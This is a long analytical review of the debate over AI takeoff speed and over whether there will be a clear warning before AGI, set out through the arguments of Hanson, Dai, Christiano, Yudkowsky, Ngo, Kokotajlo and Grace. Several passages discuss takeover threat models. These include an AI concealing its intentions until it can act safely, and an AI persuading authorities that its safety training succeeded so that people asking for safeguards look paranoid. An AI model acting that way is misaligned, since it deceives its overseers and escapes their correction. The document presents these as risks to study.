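Hanson gave AI Impacts another reason for waiting. If many people raise public alarm long before the danger is acute, he said, the public will learn to dismiss such alarms as fearmongering and take the problem less seriously when it matters.

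### Wei Dai's reply

Wei Dai drafted an answer to Hanson in August 2017 and posted it in 2019, after *How Lumpy AI Services?* reminded Dai of it. Dai assumed, as Hanson did, that AIs all over the world would advance together, but still gave four reasons for urgency.

Property rights might not survive once AIs were far more capable than people. Even if they did, AIs might take over the economy at a pace that was slow by their standards but fast for humans, leaving people with a very small share before they had solved the problem. Superintelligent AIs might also learn to change what people believe and value, and property rights offer no obvious protection against that.

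Dai's remaining reason most weakens the case for waiting. Giving an AI the right values and making sure it keeps them is an extra requirement that probably makes it more expensive to design and run. If the first human-level AIs on the market lack those values, safer ones may never catch up. The cheaper systems would already be in use by the time anyone could see the problem.

In the comments, Hanson repeated his case for saving resources until people knew more. He added that waiting could make sense even if things changed fast, so long as people had enough warning and could move resources to the problem quickly enough.

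Several readers doubted that a late rush could make up for lost time. Hanson thought solving a problem depended mostly on the total resources people put in. One reader answered that fifty Einsteins would not have invented general relativity fifty times as fast. Another guessed that the output of a software project grows with time multiplied by the logarithm of the number of programmers. On that formula, it would take ten billion programmers to do in five years what ten could do in fifty. A reader also noted that the formula would not apply if many independent teams could each look for a single breakthrough. But adding people brings diminishing returns in most research to some degree, and saved money does little to change that.

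Dai similarly argued that a researcher who declines to work on AI safety today does not cause two researchers to appear later. In Dai's view, a funder can save money, but by the time the warning signs are clear, there will probably be plenty of money and too few qualified people to spend it on.

Someone then asked what sign should prompt people to start work. One commenter replied that people in the industry would notice problems as they came up, as in any other industry. Another pointed out that some people at DeepMind and OpenAI had already noticed problems and started work. Dai likewise suggested that the signs that made work worthwhile might already have passed, and cited Christiano, who doubted foom but still thought the work urgent.

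Hanson wrote that AGI "isn't remotely close" and that a few people keeping watch would be enough for now. He also discounted the worried researchers' testimony, because people in most fields ask for more funding for their own field. Dai replied that Christiano was spending his own money on other people's research.

When Hanson asked for the best argument that AGI was coming soon, Dai admitted he didn't know a really good one, and quoted Christiano's rough estimate of a 15% chance that human labor would be obsolete within ten years and a 35% chance within twenty. Hanson called these "crazy extreme predictions" and said he would happily bet against them. He argued that automation had displaced jobs at a fairly steady rate for at least a century, and that if this trend continued, full AGI was a long way off.

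The sign Hanson trusted, machines displacing workers, may come very late, because employers need time to adopt a new machine after it becomes able to do a job. If AIs learn to do AI research before they have displaced many workers, the employment figures could look ordinary until the last few years. Dai thought the situation would be hopeless even with a clear ten-year warning, because the safest approaches seemed to depend on solving philosophical problems that might take a century. Hanson doubted that solving them would help much.

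Neither of the dates in Christiano's estimate has arrived. But Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *Quickly, There's No Time* that in November 2026 Christiano said AIs might take over within 6 to 12 months and called for a pause. Although this is a forecast, and Hanson has heard many, his claim that AGI was not remotely close looks much weaker than it did in 2019, and his advice to wait depended on that claim.

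### The case since 2022

Hanson restated his position in *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (2022). By default he expected AI to develop like energy or transport, with many competing suppliers, similar prices and gradually rising abilities. He also assumed that abilities would not grow faster than customers could usefully apply them, which would make the economy a good gauge of AI's capability. If they did grow faster, AI could become dangerous while its share of the economy, which Hanson put at under 5%, was still small.

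Hanson argued that most harm would come through familiar relationships. If an AI that schedules taxis stops sending them to waiting passengers, the firm will notice quickly and replace it. An AI that runs a whole firm or an army could do substantial damage before its owners cut off its supplies. But people already know about coups by managers and generals, and he saw no reason to fear an AI coup more. Liability insurance could cover accidents to bystanders.

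He also gave a general reason to expect smooth progress. Change is often lumpy within a narrow technology, he wrote, but the lumps average out across a category as broad as "mental tasks". How well they average out depends on whether they come separately. If $n$ kinds of task each improve in jumps of variance $\sigma^2$, and any two have correlation $\rho$, then

$$\text{variance of the average} = \sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right)$$

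If progress on 100 kinds of task is uncorrelated, the standard deviation of the average is a tenth of that for a single task. With a correlation of one half, it is 71%. Hanson's averaging therefore smooths progress much less if one better learning method improves most mental tasks at once than if each task needs its own inventions.

Hanson said he was puzzled that so many experts rejected Yudkowsky's extreme scenario and still thought AI risk was an urgent project. One reader replied that he had not engaged with their reasons, and that Christiano and others feared an AI coup even though they expected fairly smooth progress. Hanson observed that none of the machine learning systems of 2022 seemed "remotely inclined to mount a coup". This is somewhat reassuring about those systems, but it is poor evidence about stronger ones if an AI might behave well only while it is weak.

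Some of the disagreement between Hanson and Dai was about whether a gradual loss of control would be bad, rather than about takeoff. Hanson wrote in 2017 that every generation slowly loses control of the world to the next, and that keeping control over all future generations, human or robotic, seemed very hard and "not obviously worth solving". Dai thought a gradual loss of control to AIs with other values would be a disaster that called for early work, while Hanson saw it as closer to what had always happened and so saw less need for warning.

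He relied on this more heavily in later years. He returned to the subject in *AI risk, again* (2023), after ChatGPT had alarmed many people. In *AI Risk Convo Synthesis* (2023), he argued that people who are more partial to biological humans also find more reasons to worry about AI. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith replied in *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?* (2024) that Hanson was right to notice a tension, but questioned whether fearing something uncontrolled is always the bad kind of prejudice. Hanson's point may partly explain why people worry, but it has no bearing on whether AIs will do harm.

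Hanson does not appear to have withdrawn his case for waiting. By October 2026, he was writing mostly about how cultures drift, and his one recent post with AI in its title was "Don't Other AIs", from September.

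## Christiano's case for a gradual takeoff that is still short

Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, agreed with Hanson that progress would be gradual, but he thought people should prepare early, whereas Hanson saw gradual progress as a reason to wait. Christiano expected AI to transform the world before anyone built a superintelligence, and the whole transformation to take only a few years. He wrote that Hanson's detailed claims, such as that AI would be messy and have many parts, distracted from the strongest argument for a gradual takeoff. In his view, that argument was that a worse version of something is easier to build.

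### A test in economic growth

People had used "slow takeoff" for anything from a few years to several centuries, so Christiano made a prediction that could be checked against economic statistics. He predicted that world output would double over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubled, and that an eight-year doubling would likewise come before a two-year doubling. The four-year interval must end before the one-year interval begins. Otherwise the prediction would almost certainly come true, because in a growing economy any year in which output doubles is part of a four-year interval in which it at least doubles.

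If output doubles in four years, the yearly growth factor $g$ satisfies

$$g^4 = 2, \qquad g = 2^{1/4} \approx 1.19,$$

which means growth of about 19% a year. World output now grows by roughly 3% a year and takes more than twenty years to double. In a sudden takeoff, as Christiano described it, growth would go from 3% to 3,000% a year without stopping at 30%.

This takeoff is gradual only by comparison. If each doubling takes half as long as the one before, a two-year doubling and then a one-year doubling follow the four-year one, so the one-year doubling ends only three years after the four-year doubling does. One reader complained that "slow takeoff" made people think of science fiction in which human-level robots have been around for decades.

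The test also measures how steeply output grows, which is different from whether it jumps. A reply to *A slow takeoff might still look fast* works through a simple case in which AI can do any job a person can, so world output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. World output first doubles within a year when AI output goes from 100% to 300% of human output. In the four years before that, AI output rises from almost nothing to 100% of human output. With some ordinary growth in human output as well, world output slightly more than doubles over those four years, so the takeoff barely counts as slow.

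If AI output instead quadruples every year, the first one-year doubling of total output starts when AI output is only about half of human output. With human output growing at 3% a year, total output has risen by only about two-thirds in the previous four years, so the takeoff counts as fast. AI output grows equally smoothly in both cases.

### Why a worse version should come first

Christiano's main argument was that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one, because that is easier. The slightly worse AI would also transform the world, producing almost as much economic growth and military power. He thought the history of technology supported this argument very well, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

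He also put the argument in terms of money. If a company can raise enough to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier somebody could have raised half as much to train an AI that would merely transform it, and enjoyed six months of "absurd profits". Anyone who expects a sudden takeoff has to explain why nobody took that opportunity.

A slow takeoff therefore means larger effects from AI sooner. Christiano pictured people planning for AGI in a world where everything was already going crazy. He thought people who expected a sudden takeoff pictured a world much like 2018, except that someone was about to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate everyone else.

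Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) published Yudkowsky's running comments on the post, followed by a long online debate between the two. Yudkowsky objected to the word "sooner". People who expect a slow takeoff usually also expect superintelligence to arrive later, so by their own account the large effects may be further away. The correction is fair, since Christiano's claim is about the order of events and gives no dates.

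Yudkowsky's more serious objection was that an earlier system can contain nearly all the ideas of a later one yet have almost none of its effect. He said that nobody had launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with 95% of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their first airplane, but those prototypes were not just airplanes that flew 80% slower.

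Christiano replied that he had no strong view about how much of the technology would exist beforehand. He claimed that if the final system could improve itself explosively in a day, then a system from years earlier could have done so in a month, and that earlier system would have taken off instead.

They also disagreed about what to learn from AlphaGo. Christiano thought jumps like AlphaGo's happen when a large laboratory enters a field that individual programmers had been working in. He expected them to become rarer as investment in AI grew to hundreds of billions or trillions of dollars, since people would already have made the easy improvements. Yudkowsky answered that most of that money might go in slightly the wrong direction. The Wright brothers spent very little compared with total spending on transport, and the size of the transport industry did not make their airplane arrive gradually.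 He thought someone might spend a billion dollars on the right path to AGI before anyone else had spent a hundred million on it.

The size of the AI industry alone does not show that takeoff will be gradual. Christiano's argument is strong if AGI comes from improving products that companies already sell, since customers and rivals will have paid for each improvement, but much weaker if it comes from a neglected method that earns little until it works.

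### Humans and chimpanzees

Christiano thought the best argument for a sudden takeoff was the comparison between humans and chimpanzees. Their ancestors separated about seven million years ago, which is recent given that animal brains had been developing for hundreds of millions of years. Scott Alexander (2022), in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, notes that the number of neurons roughly quadruples from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees, and again from chimpanzees to humans. The first increase had no dramatic result, but the second led to mathematics, guns and spaceships. If a modest change to an ape's brain can do so much, a modest change to an AI might too, and the AI just before that change might be about as useful to the economy as a chimpanzee.

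Alexander also converted the gap into AI time. If animal evolution began 500 million years ago and AI research began in 1955, seven million years of evolution correspond to about one year of research. The comparison is very forced, as he said, but it shows why the example troubled people who expected several years of useful AI before the last step.

Christiano answered that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for what humans turned out to be good at. A chimpanzee's survival depends little on inventing tools, doing science or building on what others have learned. Simple changes might therefore make chimpanzees much better at these things, but there was no selection pressure for those changes. Evolution doesn't favor a trait because it will help distant descendants. It also acts mainly on individuals, who gain little from passing on knowledge, even though their group gains enormously.

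Christiano concluded that a process tends to improve the traits it selects for continuously, while other traits can improve very abruptly. AI developers select for usefulness, so usefulness should rise fairly smoothly. The AI equivalent of a chimpanzee would be very different from a chimpanzee, because its developers would have spent years trying to make it useful.

Christiano added that the probability of his explanation limits how much anyone can learn from the human case. Let $p$ be the probability, before looking at human evolution, that evolution would neglect these skills and then stumble on them. If it did, we would see a jump even in a world where AI progress is gradual. The chance of seeing a jump in such a world is therefore at least $p$, and

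$$\frac{P(\text{jump in evolution} \mid \text{AI takeoff sudden})}{P(\text{jump in evolution} \mid \text{AI takeoff gradual})} \le \frac{1}{p}.$$

If $p$ is one half, the human case can at most double the odds of a sudden takeoff, so someone who began at 20% should go no higher than 33%. But if $p$ is one in twenty, the odds could rise twentyfold. Yudkowsky thought that stories that explain away the few contrary examples often have a low prior probability. If this story does too, the limit is not reassuring.

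Yudkowsky accepted that selecting for generality should change the curve at least somewhat, but he thought the human case still showed what kinds of mind are possible. Evolution selected human ancestors for tasks like chipping handaxes and outwitting each other, and much the same brains later built nuclear plants. A fairly small genetic change to an ape had given it a huge range of new abilities, so AI developers might come across a similar change. Christiano could grant all of this and still expect developers to find a weak version first and sell it.

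### Ngo's critique

In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo divided Christiano's answer into two claims and doubted both. He thought it 50% likely that simple changes would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and only 30% likely that people will continually pursue every simple but powerful change to their AIs.

On the first claim, Ngo considered why other animals have so little culture. He gave 45% to Christiano's kind of explanation, that evolution does not select for culture directly, and 15% to the skills being too complex for them to acquire. He gave the remaining 40% to culture not being very useful until a species already has strong general and social skills.

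This last possibility would produce a jump even if evolution had been selecting for culture all along. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability $q$, the first failed copy comes after an average of $1/(1-q)$ attempts. Raising $q$ from 90% to 95% doubles that number from 10 to 20, and raising it to 99% gives 100. A steady improvement in memory or attention could therefore make culture far more valuable in a short time. One reader objected that some skills, such as catching a fish, are much easier to copy than others, such as building a house, so the number of skills a species can pass on might still rise smoothly.

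Ngo's doubts about the second claim seem more important, because they concern AI developers directly. Researchers can overlook a good idea for years, as they did when they dismissed neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's book *Perceptrons*. Meanwhile, computing power keeps getting cheaper. If an insight makes better use of computing power instead of replacing it, finding it later produces a larger jump.

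He also pointed out that developers choose a training task and an automatic process adjusts the neural network until it does well, so people do not design its abilities in detail. If developers can't specify the abilities they want, they may train on tasks that are easy to measure and hope that wider skills follow, as happened with the language model GPT-3. Developers would then resemble evolution in that the most important abilities would be a side effect of selecting for something else.

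In the discussion of *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Rohin Shah defended Christiano. He compared evolution to a physics student who later takes up abstract algebra and learns it unusually fast. Anyone measuring the student's algebra would see a sudden jump, because the student had previously been trying to learn physics. Shah argued that evolution "wasn't trying" to produce culture, so it doesn't matter whether people are cleverer than evolution. He expected AIs' usefulness to improve continuously as long as people judge them by it. Ngo replied that people might still spend long periods looking in the wrong direction while unused potential built up.

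Shah describes Christiano's argument correctly, but Ngo's reply still counts against it, because a company can judge every system by its usefulness and miss a better method that nobody has tried. In a footnote, though, Ngo gave a good reason why usefulness might grow smoothly anyway. People can make up for what an AI can't do, so an AI with uneven abilities can be worth a lot of money, whereas a wild animal has to do everything for itself.

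One reader calculated that, if the two claims were independent, Ngo's probabilities gave a 15% chance that both hold, and so an 85% chance that Christiano's answer fails. Ngo had nonetheless moved only slightly toward a sudden takeoff. He explained that he was criticizing a reply to an argument that itself supported another argument, and that each step left out more of the relevant considerations.

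A later post, *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, emphasizes how knowledge passes between generations. In most species, animals pass on only their genes, and what they learn dies with them. Humans also pass on some of what they learn, so knowledge accumulates. If this was the main cause of the human jump, AI has less to gain from repeating it, because developers already train language models on an enormous amount of human writing.

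### Missing ingredients, thresholds and self-improvement

Christiano answered several other arguments for a sudden takeoff in much the same way, arguing that some weaker or slower version would come first.

Some people expected AGI to depend on one missing ingredient. Christiano said this was uncommon in the history of technology, and that successful AI applications had owed relatively little to single key insights. Yudkowsky gave nuclear fission, the Wright brothers and AlphaFold 2, the DeepMind program whose predictions of protein structure had shocked specialists, as counterexamples. These examples show that big jumps occur, but both men were choosing examples from memory, which is a poor way to estimate how often such jumps happen.

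Others expected AI to cross a threshold of universality, beyond which it could keep learning until it mastered almost anything. Christiano replied that if universality is so useful, designers will give up speed or accept higher costs to get it early. AI would then cross the threshold while still too weak to transform the world. Yudkowsky found this very plausible but thought it didn't show that the next steps would take years, since somebody might run the weak universal system on a hundred times as much computing power.

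On recursive self-improvement, Christiano wrote that an AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before one that is great at it. He saw this as a further step in the acceleration already under way. In the 2021 debate he imagined a point when AI made the whole field of AI research move twice as fast. The next doubling might take six months and the one after that three. If the first had taken a year and the times kept halving, even an unlimited number of doublings would fit into two years:

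$$12 + 6 + 3 + \cdots = 24 \text{ months}.$$

Progress can therefore be continuous and still leave people very little time. Christiano expected the early doublings to take months rather than days because he thought AI would overtake human researchers when it was about as fast as they were. He saw no reason why it would have to be vastly faster first.

Yudkowsky returned to his comparison with a nuclear pile, where a tiny step past the threshold makes a huge difference, and argued that AI might go from "mediocre" to "great" in only a month or an hour. Alexander found the comparison hard to apply because an AI has no obvious equivalent of the neutrons that a pile loses. He thought AI research was more like a job that people and machines share. As AI improves, each discovery needs less human labor, so eliminating the last few minutes of it makes little difference.

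Alexander's picture fits research assistants better than Yudkowsky's does, because a laboratory can already get useful work from a program that could never run the laboratory. But Alexander's picture assumes that AI takes over the parts of research fairly evenly. If AI can do everything except one essential step that people do slowly, that step will limit the overall pace of research, and automating it could lead to a lot of progress at once. Christiano said a sudden takeoff was very likely if people refused to use AI to speed up AI research and then one day changed their minds.

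Alexander reports that Christiano still gave fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. Anyone who relied on Christiano's judgment therefore had good reason to prepare for both fast and gradual takeoff.

### Warning, but only a few years of it

Christiano thought that in a slow takeoff it would become "quite obvious that AI is going to transform the world" well before any catastrophe. Researchers would have some time to try different approaches to safety, and policymakers would have time to understand AI and respond. But he expected all this to happen within a few years, while the world was changing very quickly, and warned that "we could easily drop the ball unless we prepare in advance".

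Christiano saw gradual progress as a reason to expect a chance to act, but he did not assume that people would take it. People could also notice that AI is important without noticing that it is dangerous. An economy growing by 19% a year would draw everyone's attention to AI, but it would also make many people want more of it. Experiments on weaker systems help only if those systems have some of the same problems as the stronger ones. Christiano's later essay "What failure looks like" describes dangers that people might not be able to correct in time.

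Christiano had added that everyone would probably be "already freaking out" by the time incredibly powerful AI emerged. Yudkowsky thought this was wishful thinking. Covid had frightened the whole world, he wrote, yet the US drug regulator still worked at a leisurely pace, and rich countries didn't build more vaccine factories once they had most of the doses they needed. He suspected that people worried about AI were imagining that the public would react as they would. Governments did take drastic steps during the pandemic, so the example shows only that an alarmed government may still leave out the measures that specialists consider most urgent.

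Alexander argued that if takeoff is sudden, researchers need a complete theory of AI safety beforehand, without much chance to test it. In a gradual takeoff, he thought more of the work should go into helping governments and companies steer a stream of new technologies. He also quoted a reader, Raemon, who found the gradual scenario potentially more frightening because AI might upset any plan by changing the world before people could carry it out.

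### Whether growth would come in time

Christiano's test gives warning only if output rises before people lose control. Yudkowsky expected that it would not, writing that on his main view "growth stays at 5%/year and then everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds". Christiano put the current rate at about 3% or 4%, but the difference doesn't affect the argument.

One of Yudkowsky's two main reasons was that he thought regulation and habit would keep useful AI from having much effect on the economy. He said people could already design a vaccine in a day and spent the rest of the time getting permission to use it, so designing one faster would change little. He could imagine a company using the same technology to build a true self-driving car and a world-ending AI, and the AI ending the world a few years before regulators were due to approve the car.

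His other reason was that an AI might hide what it could do. An AI able to conceal 95% of its intentions would do nothing suspicious, because it would expect to be caught, but it could act once it was able to conceal all of them. Its behavior would then change suddenly, even if its abilities had grown smoothly.

Christiano doubted that every country would refuse to build factories, robots, solar panels and data centers once AI made them much cheaper. He thought it very likely that world output would grow by 10% in some year before any catastrophe, though he admitted that this might come too late to help. Yudkowsky thought such growth would be hard to achieve and said it would look like Christiano's prediction starting to come true.

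They struggled to find anything else to test, since both expected fairly ordinary growth until quite late. They eventually settled on a bet about the mathematics olympiad. If the two views are nearly the same about what people will see before the last few years, ordinary growth today is weak evidence against either.

Daniel Kokotajlo made a broader objection in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*. He argued that what matters is the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. Economic growth and the point of no return are both effects of AI progress, but they may depend on different abilities and follow after different delays. He thought there was a good chance the point of no return would come years before growth picked up, though he allowed that it could come years after.

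Speeding up the whole economy requires new products, factories and many cheap AIs, while gaining political power might take just one very clever AI that costs a million dollars a day to run. If its safety training had failed, that AI might only have to persuade the authorities that the training had worked and that the people asking for more safeguards were paranoid, without seizing power openly.

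Kokotajlo's historical example was European colonialism. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world output did not clearly accelerate until around 1850. One reader replied that growth was already unusual by 1700. Britain's population grew by about 0.14% a year from 1000 to 1500 and 0.39% a year from 1500 to 1700, both fast by earlier standards. Kokotajlo accepted that the example supported his argument less than he had thought. Still, few people living in 1700 could have learned from growth figures that they were about to lose their independence.

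For AI Impacts, Kokotajlo also checked whether past growth had ever broken the pattern behind Christiano's test. The three centuries after 1300 were nearly an exception, but he did not count them because an earlier doubling had occurred within the 1,200 years ending in 1200. Output had also fallen between 1100 and 1300, which made this a different kind of case. Even a perfect record would cover only output, and Kokotajlo's main complaint was that output is the wrong thing to watch.

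He proposed judging takeoff by conditions before the point of no return. In his sense, a takeoff is slower if there are smaller failures to learn from, many people are worried, the leading AIs differ from one another, several projects share the lead, and the world has already become strange. These conditions are closer to what people wanted from a warning, but they are harder to measure and may not occur together. In his example, an AGI that costs $10,000 for each hour of its thinking could gain control quickly but be too expensive to transform the economy, so output might still take four years to double. This takeoff would be slow by Christiano's test, even though people had lost control near the start.

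Tom Davidson's later report for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organization, avoids part of this problem by measuring what AI could readily do instead of what employers have adopted. He estimated the time between AI that could automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that could automate all of them. *Davidson on takeoff speeds* puts this at about three years, with significantly superhuman AI less than a year later. It compares this takeoff to skiing down Mount Everest, which is deadly even though the slope is continuous.

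## Yudkowsky's case that no warning sign would be agreed on

Yudkowsky argued in his October 2017 essay on fire alarms that the approach of AGI would never be obvious to everyone. Four months later, Christiano wrote that he expected people to have at least a few years in which it was obvious that AI would transform the world.

### The smoke-filled room

Yudkowsky took his evidence about how people react to danger from psychology. Latane and Darley (1968), in *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, had students fill out questionnaires in a room that gradually filled with smoke. By Yudkowsky's account, five of the eight groups of three students did nothing about the smoke, even when it made them cough. A student alone responded 75% of the time, but a student with two actors who pretended not to care responded only 10% of the time.

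A Lumen Learning psychology textbook gives these same results for lone students and for groups, and adds the timing. Within four minutes, 75% of the lone students had reported the smoke, but someone had reported it in only 12% of the groups (one group in eight). Two more groups reported it later.

A group ought to do better than one person, since any of its three members can raise the alarm. If each had behaved like a student alone, and independently of the others, the chance of at least one report would have been

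$$1 - 0.25^3 \approx 98\%.$$

The actual figure was 38%. Eight groups is a small sample, but the gap is very large.

Yudkowsky used pluralistic ignorance to explain why people in a group may not react to smoke. Each person tries to look calm while glancing at the others, who are doing the same, and everyone concludes that nothing is wrong. He thought people mistake their fear of looking foolish for doubt that there is a fire, which is why an alarm can get them to leave when smoke does not.

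The experiment supports the effect better than it supports this explanation. In *Beyond fire alarms*, a long reply to Yudkowsky, Katja Grace of AI Impacts recounts that the students who stayed said they had decided it wasn't a fire (Grace, 2021). Many thought it was steam or vapor from the air conditioning, and two, in different groups, thought it was a "truth gas" to make them answer honestly. In an earlier experiment, people who overheard someone having a seizure were slower to help if they believed others could hear it too. Embarrassment can't easily explain that delay, since none of those others could see what they did.

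Bystanders also behave differently when the trouble is obvious. Skeptoid, a podcast that examines popular beliefs, describes a study of video recordings of public conflicts in three places. Somebody intervened in about 90% of the conflicts, and more often when more people were around. Part of the reason may be that a bigger crowd has more potential helpers, even if each is less likely to step in. But a fight is hard to mistake for anything else, whereas smoke from a vent might be steam. So the lesson for AI depends a good deal on whether the warning signs stay ambiguous.

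### Five reasons not to wait

Yudkowsky thought that people who said it was too early for useful work were in effect planning to wait for some unspecified event that would make everybody realize it was time to start. He gave five reasons why this was a mistake.

Having a lot of time is not by itself a reason to wait. The computer scientist Stuart Russell had observed that if people knew aliens would land in thirty years, they would start thinking about it today. Yudkowsky thought that anyone with a good reason to delay would also have a schedule of what to do and when, and that people without such a schedule were procrastinating.

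Important inventions also tend to look decades away until shortly before they arrive, even to their inventors. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years off, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Fermi said he was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later his own pile started one. Yudkowsky's point was that people say "fifty years" when they can't see how to do something, and that this feels the same whether it is fifty years away or two. He did not mean that a forecast of fifty years shows the invention is only two years away.

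The date a technology arrives depends on what the best-informed people know, and nearly everyone else knows less. Three months before he finished the first nuclear reactor, Fermi could see how to build it, but a physicist who had heard nothing of the project had no way to tell that anything had changed.

Better tools also make the same work easier over time. Yudkowsky asked on Twitter how many years it takes before one graduate student can do in a week whatever the entire field could previously do with neural networks, and the most common answer was five. But he argued that researchers at the leading edge always work on what is barely possible with their current tools, so their work always feels hard, and they will worry too late if they wait for it to feel easy.

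His last reason was that confident forecasts did not seem to come from any model of progress. At a conference where a panel of well-known researchers agreed that AGI was very far off, he asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, one said a robot that could empty a dishwasher without breaking the dishes, and another said a score of 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas, which are sentences where a program must work out what a pronoun refers to. The best score was then 50% or 60%, and within a few months a paper had reported a score as high as 70%.

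Yudkowsky also cited a 2017 survey, led by Grace, of 352 machine learning researchers. One group was asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and gave a 50% chance of it happening within 44 years. Another group was asked when all occupations would be fully automatable, and gave a 50% chance of it happening within 121 years. One reader of the essay pointed out that the second group had first given dates for several particular jobs, each harder to automate than the last, and may have pushed the final date back to stay consistent. That would help explain the gap between the two estimates, but it wouldn't make them more reliable.

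Yudkowsky suggested a way for people to check whether uncertainty was what held them back. They would first imagine believing that AGI has a 50% chance of arriving within some number of years, and then imagine that everyone else believes it too and agrees on what to do. If acting feels much easier in the second case, their hesitation was not about the date.

### The law of continued failure

Yudkowsky also doubted that a clear warning sign would help much if one came. His "law of continued failure" says that an institution incompetent enough to cause an obvious disaster is usually too incompetent to fix things afterward. His example was a country that protects bank accounts with a nine-digit number stored as plain text. If a hundred million of these numbers leaked, he would not expect the country to respond well, because a country able to do so would already have used something better. Similarly,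 he thought people who dismissed aliens due to arrive in thirty years would still be saying silly things when the aliens were five years away.

Yudkowsky had noticed a similar pattern in donations to MIRI. People who had donated one year usually donated again, while those who planned to donate "next year" were often still planning to a year later.

The law is a useful warning against assuming that everyone will start acting sensibly at the last minute, but it is too strong as a general rule. Governments banned some uses of ozone-depleting chemicals, for example, after allowing them for decades. Yudkowsky himself allowed for exceptions where an institution already gets most things right and fails in only one or two steps. The law doesn't settle whether AI is such a case, which is the hard question.

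### How much depends on a sudden takeoff

Yudkowsky allowed that there could be smoke, meaning early signs of general AI, but wrote that it "is always going to be arguable". He had a good reason to think so. People don't know in advance how much intelligence a task requires, so the first impressive tasks that machines manage will tend to be the ones whose difficulty people had most overestimated. When the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, people learned mainly that a machine could play chess without much general intelligence. After any later success, a skeptic can reasonably say that this task, too, required less intelligence than people had thought.

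Yudkowsky's argument applies equally if takeoff is gradual. He described a scenario in which papers solving frightening problems appeared faster and faster, until some sober people suggested that AGI might be only fifteen years away. He expected others to object even then, because no AI was writing computer science papers or holding a truly sensible conversation. AI now does both, and people still object for other reasons.

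But Yudkowsky also gave "a significant chunk of probability" to a future in which outsiders see little until the technology is complete, as most of the world saw little of the atomic bomb before Hiroshima. He favored this scenario partly because it was simple. However, it requires much more than disagreement about warning signs, since a leading project would have to hide its work and get far ahead of anything the public had seen. Kokotajlo connected this to takeoff speed in a comment on a 2020 post about the essay. He expected AI research to be closed by the time progress became extreme, so only insiders would have warning unless takeoff was slow enough for outsiders to extrapolate from what was already public.

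Yudkowsky also claimed that people would stay about as uncertain about when AGI would arrive as they were in 2017 until very near the end. One reader illustrated this with a twenty-sided die. If someone rolls until a 1 comes up, the expected wait is always twenty more rolls, even after a hundred failures or just before the 1 appears. AGI would be like this if it depended on a single unpredictable discovery, but not if it came from many small advances, as Hanson expected. Gradual progress therefore weakens Yudkowsky's claim that nobody will know when AGI is near, but it has little effect on his claim that nobody will agree on a warning sign.

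### Were Wright and Fermi so wrong?

Kokotajlo was commenting on Aird's (2020) post *Failures in technology forecasting*. Aird agreed with most of Yudkowsky's conclusions, and with similar ones in the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*, but thought the historical cases both writers used were less clear than they looked.

Wright's "fifty years" comes from his own account in 1908. Even if he remembered correctly, it was one private remark during years of work on the problem, so it is weak evidence about forecasts that experts make carefully and in public. Fermi had called a chain reaction a "remote possibility", and when asked for a number, he said 10%. Aird pointed out that events with a 10% chance happen one time in ten, so Fermi might have been well calibrated.

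This objection counts more against people who quote only Fermi's words. Yudkowsky had given the number, since 90% confidence that something is impossible leaves a 10% chance that it isn't. Readers also replied that if experts say "remote" when they mean 10%, listeners are no better off than if the experts had been wrong. That's true, but listeners can easily fix this by asking for the number. A 10% chance of an atomic bomb is plenty of reason to prepare, so Fermi's estimate was arguably a usable warning for anyone who heard it as a number.

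Another popular example is the physicist Ernest Rutherford's remark in 1933 that energy from the atom was "moonshine." Ord stressed how soon afterward the physicist Leo Szilard thought of a chain reaction. But Rutherford's dismissal had helped prompt Szilard's idea, so the timing was less of a coincidence than it sounds, and Rutherford may not have believed what he said. One critic of the post answered that if a forecast can prompt someone to disprove it, people have even less reason to rely on forecasts.

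Aird also thought the atomic bomb was a poor model for AI, because the bomb was developed in wartime secrecy, while AI companies in 2020 published a great deal. Even so, more people knew about the work on nuclear weapons than Yudkowsky implied. Britain, Germany and the Soviet Union had their own nuclear weapons programs, and Soviet leaders knew about the German and American ones.

The biggest problem is how these cases were chosen. Yudkowsky, Ord and Russell were all looking for expert forecasts that had failed, and they found mostly the same ones. Someone searching the whole history of technology could probably find four bad forecasts whether experts were right 1% or 99% of the time. Kokotajlo replied that even hand-picked examples are informative if they come from a small set. If there have been only a hundred important technologies, and airplanes and nuclear weapons both took nearly everyone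 by surprise, the chance of another such surprise is at least about 2%.

A 2% chance justifies some preparation, but it is far too low to support Yudkowsky's claim that confident predictions beyond a year or two are rarely possible. His argument about peak knowledge is stronger because it doesn't depend on how often experts are wrong.

### Grace's answer: people escape without an alarm

Grace agreed that there would probably be no fire alarm for AGI, but she didn't think this mattered much, because people mostly manage without fire alarms, even when there is a fire.

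She found that real alarms are rather bad at breaking the paralysis Yudkowsky described. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, the person sitting among actors stayed put even though an alarm was ringing. In another film, people who heard a fire alarm waited to be told what to do, then left promptly when someone in a safety vest told them to. Ten people died in a 1979 fire at a Woolworths store in Manchester, all of them in the restaurant, where some diners had reportedly wanted to finish their meals.

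Grace argued that people usually become alarmed gradually. One person asks whether anyone else can smell something, another says maybe, and a third gets up to look. Each makes it a little less embarrassing for the next to take the matter seriously. She thought concern about the ozone layer had grown this way, from a few worried people to a 1976 report by the US National Academy of Sciences and then to bans. Worry about recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, also began with a few scientists and led to a conference on its risks at Asilomar, California, although other scientists objected throughout.

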